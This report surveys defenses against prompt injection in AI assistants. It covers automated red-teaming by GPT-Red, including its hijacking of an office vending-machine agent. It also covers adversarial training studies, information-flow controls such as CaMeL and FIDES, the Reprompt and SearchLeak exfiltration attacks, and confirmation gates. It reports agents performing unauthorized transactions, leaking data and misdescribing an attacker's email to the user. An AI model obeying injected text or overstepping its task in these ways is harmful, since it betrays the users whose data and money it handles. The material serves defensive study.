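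GPT-Red also successfully attacked a product in use, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red developed its attacks on a simulation and then used them on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and tests of new safeguards were under way when it published the results.

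### Results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI's models had been improving on static tests for some time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to known attacks through connected apps rose from 64.9 percent for GPT-5.1 to 97.1 percent for GPT-5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-5.5. Resistance to stronger attacks through search results and function calls rose more gradually, from 42.3 percent for GPT-5.1 to 91.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

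It is hard to tell how much automated attackers contributed. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI has used GPT-Red's predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2, but OpenAI's announcement gives GPT-5.3 as the starting point. If the announcement is right, the largest jump on the connected-apps test came before any of this training.

In August 2026, OpenAI added results from tests in which GPT-Red attacks the models both indirectly and directly. In the direct attacks, it acts as a user trying to override the system's or developer's instructions. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports failure rates for GPT-5.6 Sol of about 0.05 percent on direct attacks and 3.77 percent on indirect ones. Much of the gap is probably because direct tests usually give the model a clear rule to follow, while indirect tests require it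 to decide whether an action is part of the user's request.

OpenAI used the same tests for its next generation of models. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published on September 3, reports that resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The starting figure is equivalent to GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 percent failure rate, so the two results are comparable. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives figures for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table gives all these results as failure rates, in percent.

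| Model | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05 | 3.77 | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 3.32 | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 2.94 | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.01 | 0.21 | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.01 | 2.87 | Cross |
| GPT-6 Luna | – | 4.20 | Cross |

From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the failure rate on indirect attacks fell by a factor of about 18. The figures for the two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, are less certain. Cross took the indirect rates from a blog's reading of OpenAI's card and dates the results to October 7, but OpenAI's change log shows it added both models on September 22. GPT-6 Luna's rate is also higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's, although OpenAI describes both new models as substantially more robust than their predecessors. Either a number is wrong or OpenAI compared the new models with later versions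 of the older ones, which it says it sometimes does. If the GPT-6 Sol figure is right, that model fails only about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the progress is in the flagship model.

These rates are successful attacks divided by queries to the model. If GPT-Red broke a scenario on its twentieth try and then stopped, that would count as one success and nineteen failures. A persistent attacker therefore has better odds than the table suggests. If every query had an independent 3.77 percent chance of success, an attacker making 25 queries would have about a 62 percent chance of at least one success. At 0.21 percent, the chance would be about 5 percent. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why GPT-5.6 Sol was still risky to use for an unattended mailbox and why Astra's result is a real advance.

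OpenAI used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6 and then to test it, so the model had already trained against the same attacker, though the test scenarios were new. An outside check using 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan is more informative. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This confirms a large improvement, but the failure rate is still much higher than in GPT-Red's tests. Astra had its safeguards on in this test, so training may not account for the whole difference.

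OpenAI reports little cost in usefulness. Its tests of GPT-5.6 found no loss of general ability and no increase in needless refusals.

### Whether training covers only known attacks

The main objection to adversarial training is that a model learns to resist the attacks in its training data but remains vulnerable to others. Vendors largely accept this. Shi and colleagues write that training improves resistance to known attacks, but that nobody can list all possible attacks. Wallace and colleagues blame the limited size of the usual training sets, which lets models overfit to the patterns in them.

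Anthropic uses the same kind of training. Wallace and colleagues cite the company's 2025 documentation as an example of adversarial training through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for resisting malicious inputs. The inputs for such training come from human testers, other models prompted to attack, or real attacks on products. If the inputs are too narrow, Claude can overfit to them as easily as Gemini or GPT can.

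Outsiders' experience with Claude is nonetheless encouraging. Willison describes a challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant's prompt also contained explicit rules against obeying emails, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of training. Willison has long been skeptical of defenses that only probably work, but the result matches his impression that the labs' training has made injections much harder.

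Vendors answer the objection by continually producing new attacks. If the attacker improves along with the model and practices against many different defenders, its attacks should stay varied, and the model is less able to rely on memorized patterns. Shi and colleagues add that training can be useful without stopping every attack, because it increases the resources and skill an attacker needs. Producing new attacks is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the attacks differing in substance as well as wording.

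He and colleagues tested that assumption in November 2026 by running two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each tool attacked each model on 560 practice tasks, and they saved every attack that worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 percent and produced 4,282. On the Llama model, the totals were nearly equal, with 1,783 attacks from PISmith and 1,671 from RL-Hammer.

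He and colleagues then trained fresh copies of the models on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They tested the trained models on 40 AgentDojo tasks against three kinds of attack not used in training. One was static, and the other two could make about 250 attempts per task. Each cell of the table gives two percentages, first the success rate of the best of the three attacks and then the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed 61.9 percent of ordinary tasks and the Llama model 40.2 percent.

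| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5 / 54.6 | 47.5 / 60.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0 / 49.5 | 12.5 / 53.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0 / 29.9 | 27.5 / 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 15.0 / 15.5 | 20.0 / 16.5 |

In three of the four comparisons, the model trained on the larger collection of attacks was easier to hijack. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, summarized this as agents becoming easier to hijack after training on more attacks. The study compares models trained on two collections, not trained models with untrained ones, so it doesn't show whether training made the agents worse. The collections also came from different tools, so it doesn't show the effect of training on more attacks from the same tool.

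The differences are also mostly small. With 40 tasks, the gap between 25.0 and 27.5 percent is one task, and only the first row shows a large difference, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11. Zorz points out that the researchers chose these tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the rates describe tasks already known to be vulnerable. The low rates for the supervised Llama models are less impressive than they look, because those agents completed only about 16 percent of ordinary tasks.

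The study shows that a large number of successful attacks does not guarantee a good defense. He and colleagues think the tools found a few strategies that worked and kept reusing them. Both tools reward variety but measure it by wording, so they can score well by rephrasing the same attack.

To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. They condensed the descriptions into a short list of recurring strategies and scored from 0 to 1 how fully the list explained a set of attacks that had not been shown to the tools. More attacks added few new strategies. RL-Hammer's score leveled off early, at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on the Llama model, and PISmith's stagnated or declined.

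PIPETTE, their own system, builds this measure into the attacker's reward. For each attack, the extra reward is

r = s × (1 − E)

where s is 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it failed, and E is the score for how well the strategies already on the list explain it. A successful attack that repeats a known strategy earns almost nothing extra, and so does a strange new attack that fails. The resulting collections reached scores of about 0.60 and 0.77.

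PIPETTE also changes how the defending model learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score for a whole task, so an agent that obeys the attacker gets the same zero as one that ignores the attack but gives up on the user's request. PIPETTE gives feedback on individual tokens, so training can discourage the words and actions that came from the injection and reinforce those the user's task needs. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95 percent of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original. Attackers who kept adapting hijacked it and two other models on at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks. Since PIPETTE changed both the attacks and the training method, these results don't show how much of the gain came from the variety of attacks.

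This study did not include GPT-Red, and findings from small open models may not apply to it. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many defenders with the same problem in mind, and they say a good attacker should not settle into a single style. They also write that robustness "remains far from solved".

OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents it launched on GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, show what an automated attacker can miss. An internal version of GPT-Red wrote 166 malicious emails for each of 100 simulated inboxes, and none of the 16,600 succeeded. In a second test, it revised its emails over 2,638 attempts, again without success. OpenAI then had human testers pose as coworkers, marketplace sites and other automated agents. Dots resisted hidden instructions and attempts to send data to outside addresses, but the testers found weaknesses in how it handled sensitive information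 and when it asked for approval. OpenAI then changed its policy on when the agent should ask the user. It says this fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested, and that it is still working on other known vulnerabilities.

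## Limits enforced outside the model

No training method has produced a model that resists every injection, so vendors also use ordinary software to limit what a misled model can do. Most of the limits they have shipped block only particular routes by which private data can leak. Stronger designs control everything an assistant does after it reads text from an untrusted source. In tests, one such design, Microsoft's FIDES, stopped every attack that broke its rules but left many ordinary tasks unfinished.

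### What a leak needs

The attacker can steal the hotel booking by email only if the assistant can read the booking, reads the email, and can send data to an outsider. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an article about securing AI agents, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

Taking away any one of these abilities prevents the leak. An assistant that can't open the booking can't leak it. If it reads only mail from trusted colleagues, the attacker's instruction never reaches it. If it can't contact anyone outside, the booking stays in the mailbox even if the model obeys the email. But each restriction also blocks something the user may want, such as help with her trip, a summary that includes strangers' mail, or a reply to the hotel.

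Vendors have mostly tried to stop data from leaking out, which can happen in more ways than a user would expect. Besides images, links and tools that send or post data, Microsoft lists covert channels, in which an outsider learns a single bit of information from whether the assistant used a tool at all. Closing all of these channels would still not stop every harm, since an injection can delete a meeting without using private data or sending anything out.

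### Images, links and permissions

After Rehberger's report, Microsoft blocked outside images. This guarantees that an injection can't send data out in an image's address, provided that the block covers every place where the product displays an answer and that no site still permitted passes the data on. Microsoft's similar block on links covers only "certain untrusted links", so any other link can still carry data to its destination if the user clicks it.

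Microsoft's access controls limit the private data that Microsoft 365 Copilot can use. Copilot can normally read whatever its user can. A company can attach sensitivity labels to its files and use Microsoft Purview, a data-protection service, to control which of them Copilot uses or to stop it from summarizing certain labeled files. No injection can make Copilot reveal a file that Copilot can't open. Everything else the user can read remains exposed, and the protection depends on how well the company labels its files, which is a big job in an organization with years of old documents.

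Google's Gemini doesn't display any images from outside addresses. This rule is simpler than a list of permitted sites and leaves fewer exceptions to get wrong. For links, Google relies on Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous websites, and replaces an unsafe link in Gemini's answer with the words "suspicious link removed". This protection is weaker, since a link to a harmful site that Safe Browsing has not yet identified would presumably get through. Neither rule affects what Gemini does with its tools.

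Google's central policy engine covers some of that. Gavish says it holds the rules for basic tool calls, cleaning up web addresses and "tool chaining", meaning which tools an assistant may use in sequence. A chaining rule could, for instance, stop an assistant from sending mail after it opens a stranger's document, which would prevent the trifecta. Gavish doesn't list the rules, so it is hard to say what they guarantee. But keeping them in one place should help with a problem Microsoft had, where a leak closed in one product turned up in others that different teams ran.

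Google also limits Chrome's browsing agent to sites relevant to its task. An agent comparing hotels shouldn't be able to open an attacker's unrelated site, but it can still encounter hostile text on a relevant one, such as in a hotel review.

### Checking the exact address

OpenAI had a harder problem with links because ChatGPT's agents have to open unfamiliar web pages to be useful. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted sites would not be enough. Many reputable sites redirect visitors to other sites, so a request that starts at a trusted site can end at an attacker's. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

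OpenAI therefore checks the whole address instead of the site's name. A separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations or accounts, records addresses on the public web. An agent automatically opens any address in that index. For other addresses, the software directs the agent to another site or shows the user a warning. The reasoning is that an address someone built to contain a user's hotel booking did not exist before the conversation, so the crawler is unlikely to have recorded it.

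OpenAI says this safeguard is meant to provide "one specific guarantee", that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. Its reasoning supports a slightly weaker claim, since OpenAI writes only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. The safeguard doesn't make a page's content trustworthy or stop the page from misleading the agent or the user.

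By March 2026, OpenAI called this mechanism Safe Url and described it more broadly, as a way to detect when information from a conversation is about to reach a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way to do the task. Safe Url covers the pages and bookmarks that Atlas opens, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Apps that run inside ChatGPT, and programs that it writes in its Canvas workspace, run in an isolated environment that asks the user for consent when it detects unexpected communication.

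OpenAI says its trained model refuses most of the attacks the company knows of, which leaves Safe Url to deal with the rest. This division of work is sensible because a persuasive email doesn't make an index lookup more likely to fail. But when the fallback is a warning, the protection depends on the user's decision.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

ChatGPT also has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that blocks all access to the live web. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it in February for large organizations, schools and healthcare providers, and in June OpenAI extended it to personal accounts and small businesses. OpenAI intends it for people such as executives and security staff at prominent organizations, and says most users don't need it.

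In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off deep research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, and it may not show images in ordinary answers. Users can't give programs in Canvas access to the network. They can still upload files and generate images.

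Connected apps are the main gap in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, it blocks live access and changes to outside services when these conflict with its protections. In companies with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps stay on, and an app that can post messages may let data leak out again. OpenAI advises administrators to let an app write only if they are confident that an attacker couldn't see the result. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

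OpenAI says Lockdown Mode still leaves some risk of leaks from enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and new techniques. An instruction hidden in an uploaded file can also still make an answer wrong, because the setting restricts what leaves ChatGPT but not what the model reads.

OpenAI says it disables some features entirely when it can't provide "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". These include deep research and agent mode, two of ChatGPT's most useful agent features. People who keep them on still depend partly on the model's ability to resist prompt injections.

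### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, prevents outside text from influencing which actions the assistant takes. It doesn't depend on finding every route by which data could get out.

It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results under names, and the privileged model can use those names to direct where the results go without seeing them.

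In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before anything opens the mail. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize her inbox and send the summary to her colleague Anna. In simplified form, the program might be:

```
mail = read_inbox(20)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these", mail)
send_mail(to="Anna", body=summary)
```

The steps and the recipient come from the user's request. The attacker's email can't add a fourth step or change "Anna" to another address, however persuasive it is. The email can still distort the summary Anna receives.

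CaMeL is an example of the code-then-execute pattern, one of six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). All six share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful consequences.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still affect |
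|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through those results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | The content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Whether the software includes that document |
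| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads outside text for a model with tools | The text that the first model produces |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the outside text | The content of a planned message |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The action chosen before the removal |

The patterns suit different products. An action selector can handle much of a customer-service chatbot's work, because the chatbot mostly directs people to an order or a settings page. For an email and calendar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the plan-then-execute, dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. These patterns improve security by making each agent less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and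 their defenses depend on current language models. This is awkward for Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell their assistants largely on how many different things they can do.

### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible approach from Microsoft's researchers. FIDES also keeps most untrusted text away from the planning model, but it doesn't require a complete plan in advance. It labels every piece of data and checks the labels before each tool call.

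In the version with named readers, a label has two parts: whether the data is trusted, and the set of people who may read it. When the assistant combines two pieces of data with reader sets R₁ and R₂, the result is untrusted if either piece is, and its readers are

R = R₁ ∩ R₂

that is, only people who could already read both. The software then applies two rules. The assistant may take a consequential action only if trusted data alone led to it. And it may send data with readers R to a group of recipients C only if C ⊆ R, meaning that every recipient is already allowed to read it.

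The rule about readers can prevent a leak even when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his email, which includes sales figures from Priya and a message from Marco, who isn't entitled to see the figures yet. Once the agent has read both messages, the readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without a review. In the hotel-booking case, both rules would stop the theft, because the stranger's email makes the assistant's working context untrusted and the attacker isn't among the booking's readers.

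Applied this strictly, the rules would prevent an assistant from doing much after it opens one stranger's email. FIDES therefore stores untrusted text in variables, like CaMeL's envelopes, and asks a quarantined model about it. The planning model may read an answer if it is short enough to be harmless. For example, it needs only a yes or no to learn whether three emails contain a meeting request, and that is too short to hold an instruction. The quarantined model can then extract the date and names and pass them to the calendar without the planning model reading them. An attacker could still add a false meeting to the calendar this way.

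*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes CaMeL and FIDES as two versions of the dual LLM pattern and counts both among the systems that enforce fixed rules on tool calls. In practice, they differ mainly in when the assistant decides what to do. CaMeL's program sets the steps at the start, while FIDES can choose its next step after seeing a permitted result.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

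Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, using one of the benchmark's strongest standard attacks. The attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent without rules. It never succeeded against FIDES with its rules on, but it succeeded 21 times with them off, because nothing then stopped the planning model from opening the variables.

That zero excludes three attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted as successes against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues removed after checking by hand. The cases they removed across all the agents include attempts that the rules had blocked, but also actions that the rules permitted, such as sending a chat message without a link.

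The labels were also unusually good. The researchers marked a type of data as untrusted whenever at least one attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive in data the system trusted by mistake. The experiment shows that the enforcement works when the labels are right, but not how often a company would get them right. The attack was static, so the experiment also didn't test FIDES against an adaptive one. New wording should make little difference, since the rules don't depend on wording. An adaptive attacker would have to find mislabeled data or a harmful action that the policy allows.

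The table shows how many ordinary tasks each agent completed with no attack present, in percent.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. A company deciding whether to adopt it would probably compare it with an unprotected agent instead. Averaged across the four settings, the unprotected agent completed 84 percent of tasks and FIDES 50 percent. A better model recovered some of this large loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent, and its lead over the ordinary agent with rules grew to 16 points. Both models are old,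 and current ones would probably make fewer of the mistakes described below.

Some of the failures were mistakes by the model. GPT-4o sometimes mixed up variable names, or used the quarantined model for one task and failed to use it for the next. In one chat task it fetched a list of channels it didn't need, which made its context untrusted and blocked the steps that followed. FIDES also makes extra calls to a model, which adds time and expense.

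Other failures were by design. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the rules block the payment. About 44 percent of the banking tasks and 43 percent of the chat tasks depend on the content of the data, compared with 5 percent of the office tasks. These resemble the open-ended requests that Ma and colleagues found easiest to attack. A better model won't remove the conflict between these tasks and the rules. When a user tells an assistant to pay a bill as written, a rule about trusted sources can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one unless somebody has already verified the sender.

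Even with perfect labels, FIDES controls only direct flows of data, so an outsider who can see which tools the agent uses, and in what order, might still infer a little secret information. Preventing this would mean banning almost any publicly visible action after the agent has read something secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The rules also don't ensure that the agent makes good decisions. In one test, the user asked for a password change if there had been a suspicious payment. The agent stayed within the rules but changed the password because one amount was high, without reading the payment descriptions, which were untrusted.

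### First releases

Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) shows FIDES protecting an agent that sorts bug reports. Anyone can file a report, so FIDES labels the text untrusted. If the text tricks the agent into reading a file of secrets, FIDES labels that file private and blocks the agent from posting its contents in a public comment. Developers can set FIDES to ask a person before refusing outright.

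Developers have to turn this protection on and label their own data sources. If they forget to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public, which is the least safe assumption. Microsoft has asked developers whether the default should be stricter. A stricter default would interrupt more legitimate work, but a forgotten label would no longer leave an unnoticed security gap.

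Microsoft also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs on the command line. So far, the support enforces rules only for selected GitHub tools. GitHub's software labels material from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. This is a workable approximation, although private repositories can contain text from strangers.

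CaMeL is not itself a product, but Google says it partly inspired the User Alignment Critic in Chrome, a separate model that reviews a browsing agent's proposed actions. The critic receives only a description of each action and none of the page, which gives Chrome some of CaMeL's separation. Chrome does not have CaMeL's guarantee, though, because its main planning model reads web pages to decide what to do next, which CaMeL is designed to prevent, and because the critic is itself a language model that can make mistakes.

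### Reprompt and SearchLeak

Two findings from 2026 tested the rules Microsoft had already shipped. Both came from Varonis, a company that sells data-security products.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. After the victim clicked one genuine Microsoft link, an attacker could extract details such as the victim's location and a summary of past conversations, and could continue after the victim closed the chat. Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data did not apply consistently throughout a task. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and Varonis said business customers using Microsoft 365 Copilot were not affected. Underhill (2026) reported the finding on January 14 in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*.

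Five months later, a related attack did affect business customers. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Enterprise Search that again took one click to exploit. It exposed whatever the victim could find through Copilot, including emails with security codes, meeting details, and company files on SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too. Its public entry of June 4, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection, an old category of software flaw. According to Varonis, Microsoft rated it critical, even though attacks that need a click usually get a lower rating.

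SearchLeak sent the data out through an image, as the Bing Chat leak had in 2023 and EchoLeak in 2025. Microsoft had two protections against this in Copilot. One made image code in answers harmless but took effect too late. The other limited which sites could supply images, but the permitted sites included a Microsoft service that could contact outside addresses.

Deterministic rules can still work. A rule that no image may carry data to an outsider would have stopped SearchLeak if Microsoft's software had enforced it completely. OpenAI had described much the same weakness in lists of trusted sites that January. OpenAI's own check, which looks for an address in a public index, should have caught a request like this one, because an address containing stolen data would not be in the index even if it began with a trusted name.

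But the gaps have recurred too often to treat each one as bad luck. Despite Microsoft's policy of looking for variants, the same way of getting data out has reappeared in several of its products over three years, and SearchLeak began with the same kind of link as Reprompt. Varonis was surprised that such a link still worked in the business version, which was supposed to have stronger protections. A block with exceptions stops the whole class of attack only if someone checks every exception in every product, and Microsoft had not managed that by June 2026. Google's refusal to display any outside images is easier to enforce, though it may have gaps that researchers have not found yet.

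The two attacks also exploited an assumption that stronger designs share, which is that the user's messages are trustworthy. In both, the attacker's instructions arrived through the link as if the user had typed them. Costa and colleagues make this assumption, so FIDES would label such instructions trusted, and its rule about consequential actions would let them through. Its rule about readers could still stop the leak, but only if the developer applies it to trusted requests too. One of Microsoft's sample policies exempts trusted requests so that users can deliberately share data more widely. Varonis recommends that vendors treat text from links as untrusted input, which would give these systems the correct label.

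## Asking the user to confirm

Fixed rules work poorly for actions such as paying a bill, which may serve either the user or an attacker, so vendors often ask the user to confirm them. Microsoft relies on user consent where its other defenses can't adequately detect or limit an attack. Confirmation stops an injection only if the system asks at the right moment and the user refuses. OpenAI's agents usually ask when they should, at least when nobody is attacking them. But users approve almost every request, and Anthropic has begun to replace their approval with an automatic check.

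### From a planned action to an approval

Suppose the hotel-booking email has misled the model, which now proposes to email the booking to the attacker. The system has to identify this as an action that needs approval, then pause and describe it to the user. It sends the booking only if she approves.

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how the company chose which actions need approval in Operator, a browsing agent it released that January. OpenAI ranked tasks and the actions within them by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. Buying shoes, for example, involves searching, going to the checkout and paying. Operator should ask the user before it completes a purchase, sends an email or deletes a calendar event. OpenAI judged some tasks, such as trading stocks, too risky even with approval and blocked them.

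A confirmation request needs to show enough for the user to notice a problem. In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to delete all her events on a Saturday, and Gemini lists the three events it found before deleting them. In one of OpenAI's examples, Operator has written an email and asks whether to send it, with the draft open on the screen.

If the model writes the confirmation request itself, however, the attacker can influence what the user reads. In one case that OpenAI presents as a successful defense, Operator found an email telling it to take a survey and asked the user before going on. But it told her that the email was from her and that she had requested the survey. A user in a hurry might well have agreed. If ordinary software filled in the request from the tool call, with the actual recipient and text, the request would not repeat the attacker's claims.

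### Who decides when to ask

The main gates differ in what triggers them and in how much one approval allows.

| Gate | Trigger | What decides | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot drafts in Outlook | Every draft | The product's design, since the user sends the email | One email |
| Gemini confirmations | Potentially risky operations, such as deleting events | Google says only that the system is "contextual" | The operation shown |
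| OpenAI's confirmations | Purchases, emails and other consequential actions | The model | The action described |
| OpenAI's Watch Mode | Work on a sensitive site | An automatic pause when the user leaves | Further work while she watches |
| Claude Code's manual mode | Commands and file changes | Software rules | One action, or later ones too if the user chooses |

Microsoft's confirmation step for email drafts is the hardest to get around. Copilot writes the text, but the user has to approve it and send it herself, so no injection can make Copilot skip that step. She could still send a draft containing something an attacker planted. Microsoft acknowledges that this kind of confirmation makes a product less convenient. It would also defeat the purpose of an agent meant to handle mail while its user is away.

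OpenAI's confirmations are weaker because the model decides whether to ask for them, and an attacker may have misled it. If the model treats an email to a stranger as part of the user's task, it may not ask for confirmation. OpenAI designed the Atlas agent to ask before sending email, but the company mentions no confirmation prompt in its account of the resignation-letter attack. A software check on outgoing email would have required confirmation however the model interpreted the task.

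OpenAI probably relies on the model because software can't easily recognize a purchase in a browser. Operator works from screenshots, moving a cursor and typing, so the click that buys the shoes is much like any other click. An assistant that sends mail through a dedicated tool doesn't have this problem, since the software can check which tool the model has called.

OpenAI has added two triggers that don't depend on the agent's own judgment. One is a separate monitor that pauses Operator and asks the user what to do when the screen appears to contain an injection. It caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the detection rate from 79 to 99 percent in a day, so the 99 percent describes attacks OpenAI already knew about.

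The other is Watch Mode, which paused Operator on certain sites, such as an email service, if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a similar rule for Operator's successor. Once the agent used its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, Watch Mode stayed on for the rest of the task. The rule did not cover mail or files that the agent reached through connected apps. Watch Mode also detects only whether the user is present, and she may have the page open while reading something else.

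OpenAI kept Watch Mode for Atlas. Its security chief also pointed to a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). This removes much of what an attacker could steal or misuse, so security depends less on the user's attention. OpenAI warns users of its agent that confirmations and Watch Mode don't eliminate all risks.

Nassi and colleagues, whose report led Google to extend its confirmations, propose several triggers that software could enforce. The assistant could ask the user to confirm whenever it tries to act after reading outside data, or whenever it tries to use a second tool in the same step. It could also work out what it would do with and without the outside text, and ask when the two differ. If a user asks about her meetings and the assistant tries to open a window only when it has read a particular invitation, the invitation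 is the likely cause. With these triggers, an attacker would find it much harder to stop the assistant from asking. But like FIDES's rules, they would interrupt many legitimate tasks that depend on outside text.

### How often agents ask

The table shows the percentage of the time that OpenAI's agents ask the user to confirm when they should, according to figures OpenAI has published. The last four rows come from a newer test and are not comparable with the first two.

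| Agent or model | All relevant actions | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92 | – | – |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0 | 100 | 99.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 100 | 98 |

The Operator figure comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. OpenAI considers the 91.0 percent for ChatGPT agent an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports the same general score as for GPT-5.2, so the models had stopped improving on everyday actions, where they still failed to ask for confirmation roughly once in 17 times.

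OpenAI reports these rates separately from its injection tests, and the earlier system cards present confirmation as protection against the agent's own mistakes. The rates therefore measure how often an agent asks when nobody is trying to stop it. They could be much lower when an attacker has misled the model.

In March 2026, OpenAI changed how it sets the rules for when a model should ask the user to confirm an action. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model. It now trains the model to follow a written policy in its instructions. OpenAI can revise this policy quickly, and developers can partly adapt it to their own products, but the model still has to apply it. OpenAI also checks whether the model asks for confirmation unnecessarily.

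OpenAI tested the effect of the written policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. The table shows how often, in percent, the agents caused outcomes the user had not intended.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
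| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized outside message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

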